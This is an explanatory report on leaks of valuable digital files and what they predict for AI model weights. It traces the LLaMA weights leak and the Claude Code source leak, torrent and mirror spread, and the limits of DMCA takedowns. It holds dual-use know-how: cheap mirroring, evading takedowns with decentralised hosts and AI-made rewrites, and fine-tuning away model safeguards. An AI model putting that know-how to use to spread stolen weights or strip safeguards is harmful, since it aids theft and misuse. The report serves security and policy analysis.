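# What happened after valuable digital files leaked, and what it predicts for AI model weights

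## What the leaked files have in common and how the cases are compared

Some digital files are worth millions of dollars to their owners but take only hours or seconds to copy. Examples include the source code of commercial software, video game engines, the secret keys companies use to sign their software, and the weights of AI models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Such a file has leaked when it reaches people its owner did not authorise to have it. Software companies have dealt with leaks for decades, and their experience now matters to AI developers, who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model that is stored as a file.

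LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced in February 2023, shows how far apart the two costs can be. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) puts the training of the largest model at 1,022,362 GPU-hours, or hours of work by one graphics chip. All four models together took about 1.77 million. Shawn Presser, a developer who posts on the code-hosting site GitHub as shawwn, quoted a user who was renting the same type of chip for $1.50 an hour in March 2023. Presser's own figure, in an interview transcript posted as shawwn (2023), was about $2. At those prices, the final training runs cost roughly $2.7 million to $3.5 million. The whole project used 2,048 chips for about five months, which would cost something like $9 million to $15 million, excluding salaries. The range is wide partly because the reported energy use implies fewer chip-hours than five full months would.

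The finished weights of all four models fill 235 gigabytes. Presser copied them to a server in Chicago in 98 minutes. Downloading them by torrent would have taken about six hours at the speed Presser saw on 4 March. In a torrent, everyone who downloads a file also uploads pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice that anyone else has it. Because a copy of a copy is identical to the original, every recipient can become a new source.

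### What each file lets its holder do

Source code is the text that programmers write and that other software, usually a compiler, turns into a program a machine can run. Customers normally receive only the compiled program, which is very hard for people to read. Someone who obtains the source code can immediately study how the program works and search it for security flaws or for passwords that a programmer left in it. But running it also requires the right build tools and outside libraries, and often data or servers that the owner kept elsewhere.

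A game engine is the software that draws a video game's picture, simulates movement, plays the sound and loads the levels. Engines usually leak as source code, so someone who obtains one starts by reading it, and if the game is online, may look for ways to cheat. The artwork, levels and story are separate files, and the engine has nothing to display without them or replacements for them.

A signing key is a secret number that its owner uses to digitally sign software or login tokens (small pieces of data that identify a user to a service). Devices and services check the signature before they accept either. A key costs almost nothing to make, and its value comes from the machines that already accept its signatures. A thief can immediately use standard tools to sign things with it, and those machines will treat them as the owner's. But the owner may be able to revoke the key by telling devices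 and services to stop accepting its signatures, which is impossible with a text file or a list of numbers.

Model weights are useless on their own, but a thief needs little else to use them. RAND (2024), a research organisation, listed two requirements in its study of how to protect weights. One is computing power for inference, which means running the trained model to get outputs. RAND put the cost at under half a cent for about 750 words. The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might infer from the weights. RAND contrasted the cost of inference with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Frontier AI Regulation* that far more people can afford to misuse a leading model than to create one.

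Meta had even supplied the software for running LLaMA. The software's default settings were so poor that many early users thought the model was bad, until Presser changed them. The user renting the $1.50 chip ran the largest LLaMA on that one chip using quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model takes less memory.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further to alter its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost, or merge its weights with those of other models. Either process yields a derived model, which may circulate under a new name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, warns that malicious users can fine-tune away a model's safeguards against harmful requests. The warning concerns open-weight models, whose developers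 publish the weights on purpose, but fine-tuning works just as well on leaked weights.

### How files get out, and who ends up with them

A file can leave its owner through an intrusion, through someone who had permission to hold it, or through the owner's own mistake.

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other firms, was hacked twice in October 2026. In the first breach, someone used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, the attackers got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts.

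An authorised recipient seems to have leaked LLaMA. Meta sent download links to researchers whose applications it approved. Presser, who downloaded the leaked files, found a working link of this kind in the torrent and concluded that one of those researchers had leaked the model and included the link by accident. This is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Employees and contractors who pass on a file belong in the same category, since the owner had given them access.

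Files can leak without a break-in when an owner mistakenly uploads a private folder to a public site, ships a key inside a product or leaves a storage server without a password.

The available figures on how common each route is come from attacks of every sort on organisations that hired the security firm Mandiant, so they are weak evidence about leaks of valuable files in particular. According to *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026), Mandiant identified the way in for about two thirds of the attacks it investigated in 2024. Of those, 34% began with an exploited software flaw, 16% with stolen credentials and 5% with an insider. The route also affects what gets out. An approved recipient has a complete, working copy, while an intruder gets whatever the stolen account can reach, which at Fireworks included unfinished models.

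What happens after a file leaks depends on who can get it. In a public leak, anyone can download it. People set up mirrors (independent copies hosted elsewhere), and the owner sends takedown notices (demands that a host remove the material, usually under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, or DMCA). In a private theft, only the thief and chosen buyers or sponsors hold the file, so the owner has no public copy to take down. A private theft can become a public leak if the thief posts the file, but it cannot then become private again.

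Loose use of these words makes the record look contradictory. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, referring to LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true of leading models if a leak by a recipient does not count as theft. The report's finding is still hard to reconcile with the case of NovelAI, a company from which intruders took an image model. The finding also predates the Fireworks breaches, and Fireworks' wording leaves unclear whether the "incomplete models" included weights.

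### Five questions for every case

Keys, engines and models are different enough that comparing them loosely would prove very little. The same five questions apply to each.

1. How long was it until independent copies existed? A copy is independent if it survives when the owner shuts the original source. From then on, closing that source no longer ends the leak.

2. Could people still get the file after the takedowns, and which people? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls removal by hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, and adds that motivated ones can still find a copy that someone rehosted or stored. So the answer is a matter of degree.

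3. Could the owner revoke what was lost? The Fireworks breaches involved files of both sorts. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the attackers took "secrets", meaning confidential pieces of data that grant access to systems, and that the company was revoking compromised credentials. It had no comparable way to cancel a stolen dataset.

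4. What did a recipient have to add? This covers hardware, money and skill as well as any missing files.

5. Who used the file, and with what effect? The effect that matters is the difference the leak made. If a criminal could have done the same thing with a free alternative, the leak added little. Writers on open-weight models call this difference marginal risk.

A single answer can outweigh the rest. For example, ten thousand copies of a key are worthless once every device rejects it. A torrent of source code that nobody manages to build will mostly interest people who want to read the code.

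### What is missing from the record

The known leaks are a skewed sample of all leaks. A stolen file that is posted publicly gets little attention if nobody copies it, so the known cases make leaked files look more likely to spread than they are. The known cases also understate how often spies and competitors steal such files, because the thief stays quiet and the owner may not know about the theft or may prefer not to disclose it.

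*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database of AI incidents. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the people who run the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit their definitions. The biases at these stages multiply, so if 60% of incidents passed each filter, fewer than 5% would pass all six. A quiet theft of a file tends to fail at the first filter, detection.

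Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, and the chance of disclosure varies with revenue, industry and type of incident. Legal duties to report only partly fill this gap. Through freedom of information requests, Ali and Hicks found 30 cybersecurity incidents that operators had reported under the UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations in 2024, while the country's National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 significant or highly significant incidents in its 2024 reporting year. The two counts cover different periods and different sets of organisations, so the difference does not cleanly measure under-reporting. But for essential services, the duty applies when an incident has a significant impact on the continuity of the service, and a thief who copies a file may interrupt nothing. Ali and Hicks found that all the reportable cyberattacks on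 healthcare in England were ransomware, which is hard to overlook. By contrast, 36% of the attacks that the US cybersecurity agency chose to publicise concerned espionage.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends handling missing cases with a method from the economist Charles Manski, which is to work out the most extreme answers they would allow. Suppose a share *p* of known leaks spread beyond recall, and a fraction *ρ* of all leaks never became known. If none of the unknown leaks spread, the true share is (1 − *ρ*)*p*. If all of them did, it is (1 − *ρ*)*p* + *ρ*. For example, if every known leak spread and 97% of leaks are unknown, a figure borrowed from cyber incidents, the true share could be anything from 3% to 100%. If only half of all leaks are unknown, the range is still 50% to 100%. The truth is probably nearer the bottom of the range, because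 a leak that spreads widely is hard to miss.

The harm from a leak is harder to count than the copies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, notes that incident databases rely on media coverage and so overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It also cannot determine whether an incident missing from a company's filings cost nothing or had a cost that the company didn't disclose. Similarly, if nobody has reported harm from a leaked model, there may have been none, or there may have been fraud that no one could trace to that model because a scam email doesn't show what wrote it.

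### What case histories can predict

One well-documented file that stayed available after its takedowns is still enough to disprove the claim that takedowns always work, however many cases remain unknown. A case can also show why copies survived. If they survived because thousands of people had the file before the first notice went out, the same should happen to any other file that as many people want and are able to store. We can use this reasoning to predict what happens after a wanted file becomes public, but not how likely it is to become public.

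These cases can't show how likely a file is to leak, because nobody has a count of the files that stayed safe or the thefts that went unreported. Anderljung and colleagues list five examples of AI capabilities spreading from one group to others, after delays ranging from none to about two years, and warn that the examples are "not necessarily typical". Only LLaMA spread through a leak of the original weights, after about a week. In the other four, the developer had released the model or other researchers had built something similar.

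It is also difficult to tell which feature of a file produced an outcome, because the files differ in many ways at once. A signing key is tiny, works immediately and can sometimes be revoked, while a game engine is large, incomplete and impossible to revoke. If their leaks ended differently, the outcomes alone don't show which of these differences mattered, so the comparison also has to trace what the owner and the recipients did.

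The weakest predictions are about the effects of a file more capable than any that has leaked before. Presser made one in March 2023, arguing that LLaMA probably wouldn't do widespread harm because GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had prompted similar warnings and "certainly didn't cause wide-scale societal harm". That argument is only as strong as the resemblance between the two models. Presser seems to have recognized this, writing on the same page that open access to such models might become dangerous at some point in the following ten years. The harm a more capable model could do can't be calculated the way a larger file's copying time can, because older models could not do the things that people now worry about.

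## How fast the LLaMA weights spread

Shawn Presser posted timed updates while making an independent copy of the leaked LLaMA weights, and they give an unusually precise measure of how soon such copies of a file can exist. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

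### From the announcement to the torrent

Meta announced the four models on 24 February 2023 and asked people to apply for access. It licensed them for noncommercial research and said it would decide case by case on applications from academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society (Meta, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Anyone could already get the code for running the models from Meta's GitHub page, so outsiders lacked only the weights.

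Many outsiders wanted the LLaMA weights. Meta had reported that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most standard tests. The biggest LLaMA had 65 billion. Meta's choice of which applicants got access had also caused resentment. The Guardian's *TechScape* (2023) mentions accusations that the company favoured Western researchers.

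About a week after the announcement, a user called llamanon posted a torrent link in a chatbot thread on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the post to Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March. That was also Thursday in Europe and the Americas, so time zones don't explain the difference.

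The link soon appeared on Meta's GitHub page. Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub project by opening a pull request, which visitors can read while the owner decides whether to accept it. A user opened one to add the torrent to Meta's official instructions, with a title about saving bandwidth. The request also included Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the approval process. The Guardian describes the accompanying note as official-looking.

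Anyone browsing the proposals could copy the link, whether or not Meta accepted the request. The company had still not responded on 25 March. On 4 March, another user opened a second pull request with links to copies on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reproduces a 4 March post by a user named David Rose, who had finished downloading the torrent and was trying out the smallest model. So within about two days of the 4chan post, there was a working copy that neither Meta nor the leaker controlled. The first such copy may have existed much sooner, because few people announce that they have finished a download.

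### The link inside the torrent

Presser was one of the people who started downloading the torrent that weekend. In the interview transcript posted as shawwn (2023), Presser recalls that the download was going to take more than 16 hours. Impatient, Presser looked through the files that had already arrived and found a download script containing the personal link Meta had emailed to the leaker. The link delivered the weights straight from Meta at up to 220 megabytes per second. Presser was experimenting with LLaMA about half an hour later, and explained on Twitter how to do the same.

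Meta shut the link within two hours. The link had been in a public torrent for more than a day by then, so Meta either had not noticed it or had not acted. Closing it removed the fastest source of the weights, but the torrent did not depend on it, and Presser already had a full copy.

Presser then decided to replace the link. An early version of shawwn's *llama-dl* project page has an update for each step. At 2:43 am US Central time, Meta had closed the link and Presser was copying the files to a new host. At 3:58 am, 75 minutes later, the mirror was ready and the download script pointed to it. Presser rounded the time up to 90 minutes in the interview. These two updates are undated, but the next is from the morning of 5 March, so a complete mirror was available less than three days after the 4chan post, even if the post went up on the Thursday. Meta's first takedown notices followed on 6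 March.

The choice of host mattered because hosting companies usually charge for every gigabyte that visitors download. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, Presser would have paid about $12 for each person who downloaded all four models, or about $12,000 for a thousand people. Presser had run into this problem before, when trying to distribute a version of the much smaller GPT-2. This time Presser used R2, a storage service from the internet company Cloudflare that doesn't charge per gigabyte downloaded, and a later edit of the page by theshawwn (2023) describes the result as "almost free". One person could therefore offer the whole set to anyone who asked, without a sponsor or volunteers.

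### Download speeds

Presser timed two complete downloads. The first, through Meta's link, took 19 minutes and 21 seconds. The second, the copy from the mirror to Chicago, transferred about 235 gigabytes in 98 minutes, or about 40 megabytes per second. The six-hour figure for the torrent is an estimate based on a speed of about 11 megabytes per second.

Many people had no reason to download the full set, because each model works by itself and a torrent program can fetch selected files. Dividing the file sizes that shawwn listed by those speeds gives the time each model would have taken to download.

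| Model | Size | Torrent, at 11 MB/s | Presser's mirror, at 40 MB/s | Meta's link, at about 200 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 13.5 GB | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| 13 billion | 26.0 GB | 39 minutes | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 33 billion | 65.1 GB | 1.6 hours | 27 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 65 billion | 130.6 GB | 3.3 hours | 55 minutes | 11 minutes |
| All four | 235.2 GB | 5.9 hours | 98 minutes | 19 minutes |

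The torrent column is the least certain. A download of more than 16 hours, as in the interview, means an average of at most 4 megabytes per second, around a third of the speed on Presser's page. The swarm may have grown in between, or the program's first forecast may have been poor, as such forecasts often are before a program has found many people to download from. The page first listed the script as 18 times as fast as the torrent, and theshawwn later cut this to 3.6 times because the script now used the slower mirror. The estimate for the torrent stayed at 11 megabytes per second.

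Home users could not have reached the speeds in the faster columns. A connection of 100 megabits per second carries at most 12.5 megabytes per second, so downloading all four models would take more than five hours from any source. For those users, the torrent was about as fast as the mirror.

### How a torrent multiplies copies

To make a torrent, a program divides the files into many small pieces and calculates a fingerprint for each piece, a short code that changes if any part of the piece changes. The person sharing the files then posts a link, a line of text that contains a fingerprint for the whole package but none of the data. People could therefore paste the link into 4chan and GitHub in seconds, and removing it from a page didn't delete any copies of the weights.

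Opening the link starts a program that searches for other people sharing the same package. The program can find them through a tracker, which is a server that keeps a list of participants, or through other participants directly. It requests different pieces from several people at once and checks each piece against its fingerprint. As soon as a piece passes, the program offers it to others, without waiting for the download to finish. People who have every piece and keep uploading are called seeders, and all the participants together are called the swarm.

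People can also join the swarm with copies they got elsewhere. Presser downloaded the weights through Meta's link, then opened the torrent in the same folder. Every file already matched the fingerprints, so the program began uploading immediately. Meta's server therefore briefly helped supply the torrent.

A simple model gives a rough idea of the growth. Suppose everyone who has the full set makes one new copy in the time that a download takes, and nobody stops. The number of copies then doubles once per download time. If *T* is the download time and *t* is the time since the leak, the number of copies is

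*N* = 2^(*t*/*T*),

counting only completed doublings. With a download time of 6 hours, one copy becomes 2 after 6 hours, 4 after 12, 8 after 18 and 16 after a day. There are 256 copies after two days and 4,096 after three.

The result depends heavily on the download time. If it is 16 hours, as in Presser's interview, there are only 16 copies after three days. An owner might hope to find and contact 16 people, but not 4,096. Even 16 may be too many, since a single person like Presser can set up a mirror.

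The doubling formula also becomes inaccurate over longer periods. At 6 hours per doubling, it predicts 268 million copies after a week, far more than the number of people who wanted LLaMA and could store it. Growth has to slow once most interested people have the files, so the formula is only useful for the first few days.

### Why real swarms behave differently

Real swarms can be much faster than this, mainly because people upload pieces before they have the full set. Suppose *n* people want files of total size *F*, the original seeder uploads at speed *s*, each of the others uploads at speed *u*, and the slowest of them downloads at speed *d*. The time until all of them have the files can't be shorter than the largest of three quantities:

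- *F*/*s*, because the original seeder has to send out every piece at least once
- *F*/*d*, because the slowest downloader has to receive every piece
- *nF*/(*s* + *nu*), because the participants have to upload *n* full copies between them

If a thousand people start together and every speed is 11 megabytes per second, all three quantities come to about 6 hours, so in ideal conditions the whole group could finish in the time one person would need alone. Under the doubling model, reaching the same group takes ten doublings, or 60 hours.

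A mirror also speeds up the spread by sending files to everyone who asks. The number of copies grows with the number of visitors and does not depend on earlier recipients passing anything on. By 5 March people could get LLaMA from the torrent and from Presser's mirror, and others had put copies on Hugging Face.

Slow uploads are the main limit on how fast the files spread, since many home connections upload far more slowly than they download. If everyone, including the original seeder, could upload at only a tenth of the speed in the example, the minimum time for the thousand people to get a copy would rise from 6 hours to about 59. Spread in the doubling model would slow just as much, so the model is cautious only if people can upload a full copy in 6 hours.

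Many people also close the program once they have the files, and some may delete them to free disk space. If the last seeder leaves and none of the remaining participants has a particular piece, nobody can finish the download. The LLaMA torrent may have stalled this way for a while. In the comments on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, one reader complained that the torrent had no seeders, and another replied that it now did. This is only an anecdote about one moment, but it illustrates how a torrent can stall in a way that a mirror does not.

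### How many people downloaded it

No reliable count of the downloads exists. Presser told the interviewer that the tweet announcing the mirror had passed 140,000 views and that thousands of people had presumably downloaded LLaMA as a result. His download figure is a guess, but it is plausible because 2,000 downloads would mean that only about 1.4% of views led to one. That percentage is rough, since some people will have seen the tweet several times and others will have found the mirror without it. CyberScoop reported that the link "quickly proliferated" and that several torrents were available, but gave no numbers.

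Even a good record of the original torrent would have missed much of the spread. A tracker can count the people connected at a given moment, but not those who have finished and disconnected, or anyone who used the mirror, Hugging Face or a friend's hard drive. Other torrents also soon appeared. *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) lists new ones on 9 and 11 March for versions of the weights that other software could load, including quantised versions that fit on cheaper graphics cards.

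Meta later announced a much larger number, 1 billion downloads, but it has little to do with the leak. Slashdot's *Meta's Llama AI Models Hit 1 Billion Downloads, Zuckerberg Says* gives the total for the whole Llama family, and Meta published the weights of the later versions itself. The total also counts downloads rather than individual users. One reader calculated that if each person had downloaded Llama only once, the total would require a quarter to a half of the world's computer users.

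A handful of determined holders can keep a file available indefinitely, so the owner's chances of stopping the leak were about the same whether LLaMA had two thousand downloaders or fifty thousand. The number of downloaders, which is missing, would matter a great deal for estimating how many people might misuse the model or how many were building things with it.

### Whether Meta could trace the leaker

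Meta generated a separate link for each approved applicant, so the one left in the torrent was a strong clue to the leaker's identity. Presser expected Meta to have a list of every link it had issued, and said finding the leaker should only require checking the list for a match. Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta had included the identifying code specifically to catch leakers.

A match would identify the person who received the link, but someone else may have made the torrent. The recipient might have shared the link with colleagues, or someone might have taken it from the recipient's email. The recipient could also have given Meta a false name when applying. Another Slashdot reader argued that the people who would now avoid the approval process would otherwise have lied to get through it.

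Press reports on the leak give only a username, llamanon, and no later public identification is widely known. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source, and said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta may have privately matched the link to a person. That could have led to a lawsuit or a ban from future releases, but it would not have recovered any of the copies.

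The weights themselves probably contained no clue to the leaker's identity. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the one Meta was distributing and told The Verge that they matched. If they matched exactly, Meta had not put a different hidden mark in each recipient's copy. In that case, the leaker could have removed the most direct evidence by deleting one small script before making the torrent, leaving Meta with only a list of everyone who had downloaded the files.

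## Whether takedown notices removed the copies

Meta and Anthropic each sent GitHub takedown notices asking it to stop hosting leaked material, but neither company got rid of the leaked file. Meta complained about LLaMA in 2023. Anthropic complained in 2026 about copies of Claude Code, a programming tool whose source code it had published by accident. GitHub, which publishes the notices it receives, disabled hundreds of projects in the first case and thousands in the second, each time within about a day.

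### How a takedown notice works

A website can be liable for copyright infringement when its users post other people's work, with damages of up to $150,000 per claim. The DMCA, a 1998 US law, shields websites from that liability if they follow set steps when a copyright owner complains. GitHub explains its version of the steps in a guide for users.

The copyright owner sends GitHub a notice that identifies the original work and the location of the copy. The signer must swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorized to act for the owner. If the complaint covers a whole project, GitHub promptly disables it. If it covers only some of the files, the user gets about one business day to remove them. GitHub checks that the notice is complete, but leaves the two sides to argue over whether the complaint is justified.

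A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the user has to swear to that belief under penalty of perjury, supply a name, address and phone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. GitHub forwards the counter notice to the complainant, waits 10 to 14 days, and then restores the project unless the complainant has sued. People who knowingly post a leaked file have good reason not to identify themselves to its owner, so most of these disputes probably never reach a judge, even when the copyright claim is weak.

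Websites may now risk less by ignoring a takedown notice. GitHub's *Developer policy update* says the US Supreme Court ruled in Cox v. Sony in March 2026 that an online service isn't automatically liable for its users' infringement without evidence that it intended to encourage or materially contribute to it. GitHub's own policy is unlikely to change fundamentally as a result, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, but less cooperative hosts might change theirs.

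### Why one notice can disable thousands of projects

GitHub users can copy someone else's project into their own account with one click. The copy is called a fork, and GitHub records which project it came from. The original project and all its forks make up a fork network.

GitHub used to disable every fork automatically when it disabled the original project. It stopped because many forks differ significantly from the original, as GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains, and copyright owners now normally have to list each fork they want removed. There are two exceptions. If people are still forking the project and the owner has listed every existing fork, GitHub disables the whole network, including any forks that appear in the meantime. If the network has more than 100 projects, the owner can instead declare that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all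 or most infringe as much as the original. GitHub may then disable all of them.

Anthropic had used both exceptions a year before the 2026 leak. In February 2025 it exposed the code of an early version of Claude Code in a similar accident, and the next month it sent GitHub a notice about a copy there. The notice listed fewer than 200 forks by name, but GitHub (2025) disabled the entire network of 438 projects. Some of the listed forks had new names, such as "gemini-code", so a search for the name "claude-code" would have missed them. Anthropic sent another notice the same day, and GitHub (2025) disabled a network of 15 projects that people were still forking.

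| Notice | What the main project contained | Projects GitHub disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 20 March 2023 | Script for downloading LLaMA | 403 |
| Anthropic, 10 March 2025 | Claude Code, early version | 438 |
| Anthropic, 31 March 2026 | Claude Code source | About 8,100, later cut to 97 |

A few notices of this kind account for much of what GitHub removes. TorrentFreak reports that GitHub processed 2,661 notices in 2025, which affected 47,228 projects, or about 18 per notice. August and November accounted for nearly half of those projects. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes most of an earlier jump, from 6,358 projects in one half-year to 18,472 in the next, to a single takedown.

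Network takedowns can undo a coordinated effort to preserve material, at least on GitHub. When the torrent site RARBG closed in May 2023, archivists posted its collection of torrent links on GitHub and other users copied them. There were hundreds of these projects, and TorrentFreak (2024) reports that a single request undid most of the effort. The totals count only what GitHub disabled, not how many people had already downloaded the material or moved it to another site.

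### What happened to the Claude Code source

On Tuesday 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code through npm, a public registry that developers use to install and update software. The release included a source map, a debugging file that links a finished program back to the code its programmers wrote, so people could get that code without breaking in. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the map pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* adds that the map itself contained the source text, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files.

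The leaked code was for a harness, the software that gives a language model its instructions and lets it use other programs. The leak didn't include any model weights. An Anthropic spokesperson called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

The security researcher Chaofan Shou soon spotted the file, and within hours people had copied the source across GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the release and sent GitHub a takedown notice late the same day. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, the company named one project, from the user nirholas, and nearly 100 of its forks. But it said that all or most of the forks infringed as much as the original, so GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 projects.

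Many of those projects contained no leaked code. Anthropic runs a public Claude Code project where outsiders can report bugs and suggest fixes, and the takedown affected people who had forked it. PiunikaWeb (2026) mentions a developer, Theo, whose fork contained only a proposed edit to a "skill", and another whose fork contained skills, examples and documentation. The most likely explanation is that the leaked copy was part of the public project's fork network, so a request to disable the network also covered forks that had no leaked code.

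Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one project and 96 forks. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* gives the same numbers. GitHub then restored the other projects.

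Much of the coverage gets these figures wrong. Jenkins counts 8,100 notices, but that was the number of projects GitHub disabled in response to one notice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed. Dykema's *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (2026), a law firm article, still gave a figure of over 8,000 two weeks later. Anthropic's corrected request covered 97 projects, about 1.2% of the original number. Even 97 isn't a count of the copies on GitHub, because uploading the files as a new project creates a copy outside the fork network.

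The notice had an effect. By 1 April, PiunikaWeb found that direct copies had become harder to find. But on the same day, IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) reported that people were sharing the code by torrent and through decentralised storage, which keeps files on many people's computers, so there is no single company to send a notice to. Dykema wrote on 14 April that decentralised mirrors were still hosting the code.

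Deleting every copy would not have reversed all of the damage, because any competitor that had read about Anthropic's unreleased features would still know about them. Axios notes that the source code revealed dozens that Anthropic had already built, including a mode in which Claude Code keeps working in the background while the user is away.

### Rewrites that the notice didn't reach

The most popular copy of Claude Code on GitHub was a rewrite in a different programming language. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to rewrite the core of the leaked TypeScript program in Python, and published the result as claw-code. It reportedly collected 100,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in a single day.

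Accounts differ on when Jin rewrote the code. Dykema says the rewrite was online before GitHub could process Anthropic's request. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) repeats a report that the programmer started after the request, to keep the information available without risking a takedown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, says only that such rewrites appeared within 48 hours. The order makes little difference to the outcome, because Anthropic's notice covered direct copies but not the rewrites.

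AI tools have made this kind of evasion quick and easy. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026), AI programming agents rewrote six open-source Python projects and kept repairing each new version until it passed a fixed set of tests. No human edited the code. In 15 runs on one project, with five agents and three prompts, every rewrite eventually passed. The initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes.

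The researchers then had three agents each redesign all six projects from scratch three times. They compared the results with the originals using JPlag, which detects copied code even if someone has renamed or rearranged parts of it. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity, and 34 of those also passed the tests. Rewrites of unrelated projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, so many of the redesigned programs looked only slightly more similar to their originals than unrelated programs did to each other.

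The experiment undermines similarity scores as evidence. Every agent had access to the original, yet most of the redesigned versions scored low. The scores also varied a lot by chance. In 7 of the 18 combinations of project and agent, three identical runs scored on both sides of the 25% line. These results don't establish that an agent can reproduce any leaked product overnight. The largest project in the experiment had about 10,000 lines, a fiftieth of the size of Claude Code, and the tests ran only 20% to 58% of the original code. Jin also rewrote only the core of the program.

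Anthropic could still have a case against claw-code. Copyright protects how code is written, but not its ideas or functions. Dykema therefore argues that the rewrite infringes if it copies enough of the protected expression, perhaps including the program's structure. Programmers who want to copy a rival's functions legally often use a clean room. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code builds from it. An AI agent that reads the source and writes the replacement skips that separation. Dykema also doubts that fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses, would protect a competing product built from leaked, unpublished code.

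Nobody had tested those arguments in court when Jenkins wrote on 30 April 2026, and claw-code was still online. In August, *Vibe Coding* reported that the rewrites remained on decentralised platforms outside US jurisdiction, and concluded that large source code leaks are now effectively irreversible.

### Meta's notice against llama-dl

Meta's notice to GitHub about llama-dl, Shawn Presser's project for downloading LLaMA, is dated 20 March 2023, 17 days after the torrent appeared on 4chan. OpSec Online sent it on Meta's behalf. The notice used the same wording about a representative number of forks, and GitHub disabled all 403 projects in the network (GitHub, 2023).

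The takedown removed Presser's download script but not the weights, and the torrent worked without the script. Presser could copy the weights in 98 minutes. At that speed, one person could have made about 250 copies, one after another, in the 17 days before Meta wrote to GitHub.

A draft counter notice for llama-dl, dated 31 March 2023, has circulated online. It argues that copyright doesn't cover LLaMA's weights, but somebody asked an AI model to write it, and the sender's name and address are blank. GitHub publishes complete counter notices after removing personal details, so a copy published by GitHub would be much better evidence that Presser or anyone else had filed one. It's unclear whether anyone did, or whether GitHub ever restored the project. A valid counter notice would have forced Meta to choose between suing and letting the project return, and a lawsuit might have made a court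 decide whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

### Whether copyright protects model weights

The main argument against copyright in weights is that no person writes them. Training software sets the numbers by adjusting them repeatedly, and the developers couldn't predict any particular one. US copyright law requires a human author. According to Jenkins, the appeals court ruling in Thaler v. Perlmutter, which the Supreme Court declined to review, appears to rule out copyright in works that an AI system creates on its own. The US Copyright Office similarly refuses protection when the system rather than a person determines the traditional elements of authorship. The ruling and the Office's policy concern what AI systems produce rather than the weights, but the reasoning applies fairly naturally to numbers that a training program calculates.

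Weights also look more like data or machinery than like writing. GitHub warns people considering a takedown notice that facts, including data, are generally not copyrightable. A defender of Presser could argue that the weights record statistical patterns in text and serve a purely functional purpose.

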